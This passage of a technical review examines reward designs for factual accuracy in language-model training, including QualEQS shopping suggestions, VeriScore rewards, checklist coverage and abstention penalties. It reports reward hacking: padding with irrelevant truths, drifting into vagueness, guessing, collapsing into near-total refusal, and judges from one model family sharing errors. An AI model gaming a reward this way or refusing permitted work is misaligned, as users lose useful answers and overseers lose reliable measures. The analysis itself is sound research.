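| GRPO alone | 51.9 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 96.8 | 84.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 76.9 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
| Full QualEQS | 86.1 | 90.6 | 94.7 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Qwen-Flash | 75.4 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 98.6 | 96.4 |

Fine-tuning alone raised strict accuracy by 13.8 points and GRPO alone by 15.2, but together they raised it by 40.2. Fine-tuning probably helped GRPO by giving it more good sets to learn from. The effect is clearest in information gain, which neither method improved alone. GRPO alone may have lowered it slightly, but the combination raised it by more than 8 points. The final system beat Qwen-Flash, the model it was trained to imitate.

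Most of the improvement was in answerability. The share of suggestions that failed this criterion fell by 32.6 points, from 37.9% to 5.3%, compared with drops of 10.4 points for information gain and 3.2 for factuality. Factuality failures fell from roughly 74 to 26 out of about 1,500 suggestions. That is a large proportional drop, but there was little room to improve because the untrained model rarely wrote anything the judge considered impossible. Even Qwen3-0.6B, which had only 11.8% strict accuracy, passed the factuality check 95.5% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence that a policy has its product facts right.

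The answerability figure may also depend heavily on whether the model writes as the user or as the assistant. Chat models learn to speak as the assistant, so before fine-tuning they can easily ask the user what they want to buy, which the judge counts as unanswerable. Imitating Qwen-Flash would correct this habit quickly, which would fit the 20-point rise from fine-tuning alone. Sun and colleagues don't separate these errors from out-of-scope questions, so it isn't clear how much better the policy became at recognizing what the assistant can do.

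They attribute the rise from 76.9% to 86.1% to selecting uncertain inputs, but their own ablation suggests that selection accounts for about half of it. A version that used all the unclicked inputs reached 81.6%, so the extra data added 4.7 points and choosing the data by variance added another 4.5. The second gain is about 22 of the 500 test messages. It is larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was under one point, but the choice of test messages adds a margin of roughly three points either way to each score.

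QualEQS did well on recommendations, product questions and small talk but was weaker on questions about the platform, such as delivery or returns. This may be because the answers depend on one company's policies, which a model can't work out from general knowledge of shopping. A judge without access to those policies is also least reliable on these questions.

Annotators removed test messages that were unclear, badly misspelled or only one word long. Shoppers do send such messages, and the instructions for writing suggestions include a separate rule for them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the system works in the conversations where users most need help.

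Comparisons with other companies' models need extra care. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored only 77.4% on factuality, well below the 99.3% of OpenAI's older and weaker GPT-4o mini. Gemini's valid rate was 62.9% and its answerability 64.2%, so at most 1.3% of its suggestions were answerable but failed another criterion. Nearly all of its factual failures therefore failed answerability too. Badly formatted output or failed judging calls could explain this overlap if they counted as failures on every criterion. A false price or an invented product would not normally make a suggestion fail both.

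### The evaluator and the reward share their rules

Qwen3-Max graded the test using the same three criteria that produced the reward. The test is good evidence that the policy learned to satisfy those criteria, but it can't show whether satisfying them makes suggestions better in other respects. In the medical experiment, the score on the kind of checklist used in training rose while the score on the physicians' criteria fell by half. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that the measured fall was smaller with a judge from the reward judge's model family than with an unrelated judge. QualEQS had neither separate criteria nor an evaluator from another model family.

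Almost every part of QualEQS comes from the Qwen family, including the policy, the model it imitated, the reward judge and the evaluator. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared judges from different families on the same responses and found that each family favoured its own. Judges also tend to favour models trained on text from related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured an average bias of 23.6% when one model both wrote the training data and judged the result, 8.9% when the two models were from the same series, and 2.8% when they were from different series of one family.

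Judges do not always favour their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was 2.78 percentage points harsher on Qwen models than the other judges were. Favouritism is also unlikely to explain the rise from 36.7% to 86.1%, because both figures are for versions of the same Qwen model. It matters more for the smaller gap between 86.1% and the 70.5% reached by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

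Shared mistakes are a greater concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Having a second model check the first helps less than it might seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With n judges and an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges they are worth is:

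effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten judges, this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Two judges with the same correlation would count as about 1.7 independent judges, and two from one family probably as fewer. If Qwen-30B-A3B accepts a question about a battery size that the product doesn't have, Qwen3-Max may well accept it too. A policy that learned to write such questions would then appear to have improved.

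The comparison with human annotators is the only check from outside the Qwen family. People and Qwen3-Max agreed on 90.4% of 500 suggestions. The 9.6% they disagreed on is about as large as the 9.4% of the final system's suggestions that Qwen3-Max judged wrong, so the true error rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many suggestions in the sample were good. If people approved 90% of them, a judge that approved everything would have agreed 90% of the time. Reporting how often the judge also rejected the suggestions that people rejected would settle this.

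### What the live tests measured

Alibaba also tested versions of the system with real shoppers. QualEQS raised the number of distinct users who took part in a chat by 6.81% compared with a version trained by GRPO. Across three experimental groups, models with higher strict accuracy also had higher engagement. Sun and colleagues present this as a strong positive correlation between the offline test and live performance.

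Three groups are too few to establish that. If strict accuracy were unrelated to engagement, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The models also differed in more than strict accuracy, since further training can change a suggestion's length, tone and subject.

The engagement measure is closer to clicks than the paper's title implies. It counts anyone who starts or joins a chat, and clicking a suggestion sends a message, so a click presumably counts. More tempting suggestions, such as the researchers' example of an iPhone for one dollar, could raise the figure even if the responses were poor.

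The only other live measure was the total number of chat interactions, such as messages sent, including repeat interactions by the same user. Neither measure shows how many suggestions were false or unanswerable. To measure both faults directly, Alibaba could send the assistant a few hundred of the suggestions shown to each group and have people check its responses against that day's catalogue.

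## Raising accuracy without making the output shorter, vaguer or off topic

A model can raise its factual precision by leaving out whatever might be wrong, without getting better at telling true from false. When Li and colleagues rewarded truthfulness alone, the answers became more accurate but covered little more than half as much. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this, but all the experiments in this section concern answers, mostly long ones, rather than suggestions. A suggestion can't get much shorter than one sentence, but it can get vaguer, so a shop would need to adjust these methods somewhat before using them.

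### Meta's three-part reward

Chen and colleagues, the Meta team that sped up VeriScore, give a badly formatted answer −1. Any other answer gets:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if preferred to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number that search results support, and λ and μ are weights. The first term is close to factual precision, but with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, though each extra claim is worth less than the one before. For the third term, the model that training started from writes its own answer and then judges whether that answer or the trained model's is better.

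| Answer | Plain precision | F / (T + 1) | log(1 + F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true claim out of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 50 true claims out of 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 3.93 |
| 40 true claims out of 50 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 3.71 |

Plain precision gives an answer with one true claim and no false ones the same score as an answer with 50 true claims and no false ones, and a higher score than an answer with 40 true claims out of 50. Adding 1 to the denominator corrects this only for extremely short answers, since four true claims out of four score 0.80 and still beat 40 out of 50, which score 0.78. The detail term favours long answers more strongly, but it doesn't count false claims, so 40 true claims score 3.71 whether the answer also contains 10 false claims or 60.

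The formula also implies how sure a model should be before it adds a claim. Under the first term alone, an extra claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current score. For the answer with 40 true claims out of 50, this threshold is 78%. Adding the detail term at λ = 0.1 lowers it to about 70%. The model gets a higher expected reward by leaving out any claim below the threshold, even the one the reader most needs.

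Neither of these terms measures whether the claims answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail while saying almost nothing about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could score well by answering every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article. The third term is meant to prevent this.

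### What Meta's experiments measured

Meta's version of VeriScore is fast enough for training because it sends all the sentences to the claim extractor together, verifies the claims in parallel and runs many web searches at once. Meta used eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs to do this.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They first fine-tuned it on the most precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 synthetic questions, then ran GRPO on about 4,000 more. Their variant of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids magnifying noise. They tested the model on six sets of prompts: LongFact (questions about specific objects and concepts), FAVA (requests for information), AlpacaFact (instructions from real users), Biography, and the hardest parts of Factory and FactBench, which contain prompts that models often answer wrongly.

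On average, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but GPT-4o rated its answers better in only 37.8% of comparisons.

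The gain in detail was uneven. Supported claims barely increased on LongFact and FAVA but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory, the only set where GPT-4o preferred the original model more often than not. The overall gain may be closer to 20%, because the original model's six separate figures average 24.1, not 23.5.

The main model had λ set to 0, so the detail term played no part in the extra detail. Chen and colleagues compared it with other combinations:

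| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
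| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone didn't reduce the number of supported claims. One reason may be that fine-tuning had already cut that number to 17.5, leaving room for it to grow. But the reward did make answers less relevant, judging by GPT-4o's preference for the original model's answers.

Adding the detail term without the preference term produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the answers had filled up with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at precision and unsupported claims would have missed this. The preference term lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone, and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. With λ at 0.1, the win rate did not stay above 50% even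 with the preference term.

No people rated these answers. Training used the faster version of VeriScore and a Llama judge, while the final tests used the original VeriScore and GPT-4o, so the gains don't depend on one checker. But both versions of VeriScore extract claims and search Google in much the same way, so they may make the same mistakes.

### One verdict for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the share of supported claims as the reward with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. This is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise.

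Each training prompt comes with up to ten web pages collected before training, and prompts with fewer than three were dropped. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages most relevant to the prompt and answer. Qwen3-32B then compares them with the whole answer instead of splitting it into claims, so the check handles two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

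Giving the whole answer a single true-or-false verdict removes the incentive to pad. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, two of them false. Its precision is 0.8, and adding 20 safe, general facts would raise that to 28/30, or 0.93. Under the binary reward, the answer gets 0 with or without the padding, provided the verifier catches a false claim. The model can raise its score only by removing or correcting both errors.

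The paper gives two starting figures for the share of wrong claims in long answers. The 76.2% in the introduction covers biographies alone, while the 61.9% in the results section averages biographies with WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B. Every column except the last shows the percentage of claims or answers that were wrong. AlpacaEval is a test of general helpfulness in which a judge model compares answers, with a correction for length.

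| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average, long answers | Average, short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Continuous VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

On long answers, the two rewards reduced errors by similar amounts but differed mainly in their effect on helpfulness. The AlpacaEval win rate fell by 0.8 points with the binary reward, which the paper reports as a relative change of −1.4%, and by 12.5 points with the continuous one (−22.8%). The contrast was weaker for the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the win rate rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with the binary reward and fell to 38.4 with the continuous one.

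The model trained with the binary reward also did much better on short factual questions, mainly because it learned to reply "I don't know". It hadn't learned new facts. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6%, up from 20.2%, on one set and 48.8%, up from 48.2%, on the other).

The trained model's biographies contained fewer than half as many claims as before (13.6 instead of 30.0), but almost as many correct ones (8.6 instead of 8.8). This is close to ideal, since nearly everything the model dropped was wrong.

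The binary reward favours short answers even more strongly than precision does, and the KL penalty has to counteract this. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, independently of the others, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21%. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, one version of the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 solved the problem. The main 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without the same collapse, so developers can't assume a setting will carry over from one model to another.

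### Inventions that nothing contradicts

The verifier is instructed to award a 1 even when an answer includes information that the web pages don't mention, so an invented detail passes unless one of the eight passages contradicts it. This could be a serious gap, because VeriScore's annotators found that search results rarely contradict a claim outright.

The gap seems to have had little effect on accuracy in these experiments. Error rates still fell sharply in the final tests, which counted a claim as wrong unless the evidence supported it. The gap would matter more in a shop. If a suggestion asks which colours a non-existent router comes in, there is probably no web page stating that the router doesn't exist.

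Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) had lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability, which include AlpacaEval. This rule made a large loss unlikely in the final binary model, which partly explains its stable helpfulness scores.

They applied a similar rule to the continuous reward, ending that run after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to protect scores on the same tests. But the model they reported had lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval and about 20% on Arena-Hard, a similar test, so it should have failed the 10% rule. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B lost 35% on Arena-Hard. An earlier checkpoint from the continuous run might have stayed more helpful, but its errors would probably have fallen less.

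### Whether a binary score is better

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit both matter to their design. They tried three alternatives. Rating the whole answer from 0 to 10 led the model to adopt styles the verifier scored highly. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction led to true but less relevant statements. Turning VeriScore into a binary score also made the answers less helpful, but the cut-off was 0.5, so an answer could pass with half its claims unsupported. A stricter cut-off would have been a fairer comparison.

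Their continuous reward may also have been weaker than Meta's. The description mentions VeriScore but no preference term, and Meta's own experiments show that precision without that term makes answers worse. *Only Say What You Know* describes a comparison that included all of Meta's terms. Using VeriScore's combined measure of precision and recall, averaged over five sets of prompts, it found almost no difference:

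| Model | Untrained | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

This measure doesn't cover relevance, so it can't show whether one reward produced more padding. It does suggest that a continuous score is not much worse at improving factual content. Neither reward helped the two smallest Qwen models much.

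In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and Xiaomi also found little difference between continuous and binary factual scores. Their continuous score was the share of claims that had support, and their binary score was 1 only if every claim in the answer had support. Training with the continuous score made individual claims slightly more accurate, but its advantage was smaller for whole answers. Together, these results suggest that including some measure of usefulness matters more than whether the factual score is continuous or binary.

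Supervised training can also shorten answers without making them less valuable. In *Only Say What You Know*, researchers labelled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 remove whatever depended on the unreliable steps from the final answer, and trained the model to imitate the result. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.79 after this training, higher than with either reward. In a separate measurement on three Qwen models, the full method made answers 56 to 63% shorter. The models' combined scores still rose, so most of the omitted text had probably added little.

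### When shorter answers lose true information

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues gave an answer a reward of 1 only if every claim was supported. They subtracted up to 0.2 each for formatting faults and thin content, and used no KL penalty. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The last column is the product of the previous two.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
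|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

The effect depended on how accurate the model was before training. Most claims in its biographies were wrong at first, and training removed many of them while raising the number of supported claims. On the other two tests, the model was already right more than 80% of the time, and training raised its accuracy by seven to ten points but cut its supported claims by 30 to 45%. Shopping suggestions may be closer to the second case, since QualEQS's judge found few factual errors in them even before training.

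Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore the missing detail. The first gave an extra reward when a judge rated the answer more informative than the original model's. This didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge still favored the shorter, more accurate answers despite instructions to ignore accuracy. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer, counting trivial and false claims the same as useful ones. This made the answers longer, but they were the least accurate of any version on all three tests.

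### Rewarding what the answer should contain

The same group later replaced general measures of detail with a checklist for each question. For Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, two commercial models wrote each checklist and a third merged them into at most 25 points, some required and some optional. The coverage score gives most of the credit for the required points:

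coverage = 0.8 × (required points covered / all required points), until every required point is covered

coverage = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / all optional points), after that

Optional points can't make up for missing required ones. If a question has five required and four optional points, an answer that covers four required points and all the optional ones scores 0.64, while an answer that covers all five required points and two optional ones scores 0.9.

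The final reward adds three scores:

reward = 0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference

Support is 1 if every sentence in the answer is supported, and 0 otherwise. Preference is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The next table compares this reward with simpler ones, using results averaged over four tests. "Supported" is the share of answers in which every sentence is supported.

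| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: supported | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, claim count, preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support, coverage | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Support, coverage, preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |
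| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |

Rewarding support alone made both models cover less, and rewarding coverage alone made both produce far more unsupported statements. Rewarding support and coverage together worked especially well for the DeepSeek model, which kept almost all the gain in supported answers and covered more than it had before training. Qwen3-4B's accuracy improved much less, partly because one of the tests requires writing biographies from memory, and nearly all its answers on that test contained unsupported claims. When the model had a source document, the three-part reward raised the share of supported answers from 44% to 58% and coverage from 0.60 to 0.75. Rewarding support alone raised the share to 81% but cut coverage to 0.43.

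The third row of the table resembles Meta's reward but isn't a fair test of it, because Wang and colleagues replaced the share of supported claims with their all-or-nothing support score. An answer with one unsupported sentence therefore received no reward for support.

Under the weights in the three-part reward, a model can also gain by guessing when a guess lets it cover enough extra points. An answer that contains an unsupported sentence but covers everything and wins the comparison gets 0.5, the same as a fully supported answer that covers nothing and loses the comparison.

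Rewarding a model only for covering a checklist can make its answers much worse. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical questions. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long, and GPT-5.4 chose them over the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time. Adding two general points to each checklist, one for necessary content and one for correct content, raised this to just 4.3%. A model can miss both points and still score well on the many others.

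Their solution was to check each sentence and count it towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary. To decide what is necessary, a grader matches sentences to checklist points, and one unit of credit for each point is split among the sentences that match it. If three sentences give the same dosage, each gets a third of a unit and may fall below the threshold for being necessary. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which is low if either is low. With precision at 0.2 and coverage at 0.9, it is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55.

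With this reward, coverage was 32.5%, close to the 35.7% from rewarding coverage alone, and precision was 53.2% rather than 25.5%. The answers were preferred to the original model's in 68.0% of comparisons. Using an ordinary average in training lowered coverage to 26.2%, because the model could make up for missing content with higher precision. The method relies on the grader to judge necessity, which is difficult. Its verdicts on necessity correlated at only 0.53 with the majority view of three leading models, compared with 0.70 for correctness.

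### Vagueness in a one-sentence suggestion

Long answers can become vaguer as well as shorter. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, Meta's model originally invented a figure for annual emergency department visits. After training, it wrote only that the department was one of the busiest in the city, which was better. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes deliberately making the uncertain parts of a text less specific instead of deleting them. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes training a model to match its specificity to its confidence.

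A reward can also encourage vagueness when the model doesn't need to be vague. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that training on VeriScore tended to produce superficial descriptions that were almost certain to be true. Vagueness is also the easiest way to avoid errors in suggested questions. "Which Xiaomi routers under 2,500 PHP support Wi-Fi 6?" can become "Which routers support Wi-Fi 6?" and then "Can you recommend a router?", and each step removes details that could be false.

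Suppose the shop certainly has routers with Wi-Fi 6, and there is a 70% chance that one of them is a Xiaomi model under 2,500 PHP. Suppose also that a checklist for router requests has two required points, budget and features, that a judge prefers only the most specific question to the reference, and that the checker is always right. If each question's presupposition counts as a single claim, the expected rewards are:

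| Suggestion | F / (T + 1) | No contradiction | Support, coverage, preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you recommend a router? | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Which routers support Wi-Fi 6? | 0.50 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Which Xiaomi routers under 2,500 PHP support Wi-Fi 6? | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Meta's first term favours questions with safe presuppositions, even if the questions are pointless, such as "Which of your phones have screens?" The binary reward makes the vaguest question as good as any other. A KL penalty wouldn't help much, because the original model is already fairly likely to write bland questions. Adding 0.1 for being preferred, as Meta does, would make a more specific question worthwhile only if its chance of being true were above 90%.

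Of the three rewards, only the checklist reward favours the specific question, but it may do so too strongly. Even with only a 50% chance of being true, the specific question would still score higher than the Wi-Fi 6 question. QualEQS favours specific questions even more strongly, since it gives a vague question no reward.

A developer can set this threshold directly. *Only Say What You Know* gives the rule for deciding whether to include a statement when a true one is worth u₁, a false one costs u₂ and leaving it out is worth nothing:

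include the statement if its probability of being true is at least u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

The same rule works for choosing between a specific question and a vague one. If a false suggestion does three times as much harm as a true, specific one does good, the policy should write the specific question only when it is at least 75% sure that the question is true. Rewards of 1 for a true specific question, 0 for a false one and 0.75 for a vague one set this threshold. Searching the catalogue before writing, as in QueryAgent-R1, would often show whether the specific question is safe.

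## Rewarding the choice to give no answer or no suggestion

A model that is unsure of a detail can make it vaguer or abstain. An assistant can abstain by replying "I don't know", and a system that suggests questions can show fewer suggestions. The experiments on rewarding abstention concern answers, so applying them to suggestions takes further reasoning.

### When guessing pays

If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The model therefore gets more reward on average by guessing, however unsure it is.

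To change this, a wrong answer has to score lower than an abstention. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then:

expected reward for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

Abstaining earns a reward of 0, so answering is better only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold is 1/2 when c = 1 and 3/4 when c = 3. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when c = 1, where its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but abstain when c = 3, where it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. This is the same rule as in *Only Say What You Know*, with a true statement worth 1 and a false one worth −c.

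The same rule can score finished systems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state the threshold in their instructions. (It pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial products with a penalty of 4, which implies an 80% threshold. It leaves both out of the instructions to measure how readily the products abstain by default.

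### What ordinary training does to refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how much ordinary reinforcement learning encourages guessing. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems and instructed them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. The test problems had no solution, for instance because a key number was missing. On one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of the problems before training and 8% afterwards.

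Search agents, which decide what to look up, show the same effect. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) hid the Wikipedia passages that contained the answers to its test questions. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training. After 100 training steps in which it was rewarded only for correct answers, it abstained on 3 to 14%, even though its instructions allowed it to abstain.

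Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions and paid 1 for refusing them. The next table compares ordinary training with this mixture:

| Model | Refused: unsolvable maths | Refused: unanswerable factual questions | Solved: school maths | Solved: competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
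| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The mixture raised refusals above their original level in the three larger models but lowered accuracy by a few points. The smallest model needed 30% unsolvable problems in the mixture before it refused about 90% of such problems. Larger shares lowered accuracy further. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

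The figures for factual questions are less impressive than they look, because that test contained only unanswerable questions. A model that refused every one would have scored 100%, and all the accuracy tests were in maths. The reward also still encourages guessing on hard problems, because refusing a solvable problem scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. It teaches a model to spot faulty problems, which is different from recognizing when a sound problem is too difficult for it.

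### Separating abstentions from wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which they call a hallucination. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. They used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets.

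Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If everything except a correct answer earns −1, both rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. With the three-valued reward, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group instead contains an abstention and a correct answer, the abstention gets −1. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it tends to get wrong and to answer those it tends to get right. (The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues encouraged abstention by another route, since "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns 1.)

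The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, with retrieved documents to read, were:

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued one halved the number of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On difficult questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. Accuracy fell more without documents. Averaged over the four question sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%, and it abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions.

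Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a reward of a and a wrong answer still earns −1, answering has the higher expected reward when p is greater than (1 + a) / 2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

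Raising the reward for giving no answer from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the answers given up would have been right, which is consistent with the threshold for answering moving from 50% to 75%. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only about 13% of the answers given up would have been right, so that step lost few correct answers.

They conclude that 0 is the best setting, but their measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, is the same as the reward at that setting. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

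### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

Choosing c carefully may not be enough. Yang and colleagues prove that when a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Suppose two of eight rollouts abstain and six are wrong. Whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 3, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

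This can teach a model to abstain even when answering has the higher expected reward. With c = 0.1, the threshold is about 9%, so a model with a 20% chance of being right should answer, for an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12. But if six of eight rollouts answer, all six will be wrong in about 26% of groups, and the two abstentions will then get the large advantage above. In the other groups, answers do better than abstentions on average, but usually by much less. Averaged over all possible groups, the advantage of abstentions is about 0.28 higher than that of answers, so the update favours abstaining.

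In Yang and colleagues' experiment with c = 0.1, abstention on questions whose evidence was available reached 61 to 79% within 50 steps. Their solution is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Meta did for other reasons. The penalty then worked as a dial. As c rose from 0 to 0.2, abstention on questions with hidden evidence rose from 31.3% to 44.9%, while accuracy on intact questions fell from 24.7% to 20.9%. (Abstention was already substantial at c = 0 because this reward also pays 1 for abstaining when the evidence is missing.)

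### Setting the reward question by question

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme collapse in search agents. The agents received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing. A refusal reward of 0.05 should make refusing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 5%. Yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained from scratch this way, refused 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. Refusing is far easier to learn than searching several times and combining the results. The cancellation in GRPO probably made this worse, because in a group without a correct answer, a refusal rewarded with 0.05 gets the same advantage as one rewarded with 0.9.

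Their method, Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), sets a separate payment for each question. They first measure how often a model that doesn't abstain gets the question right. If that success rate is p, the basic payment for refusing is:

payment = 1 − p^γ

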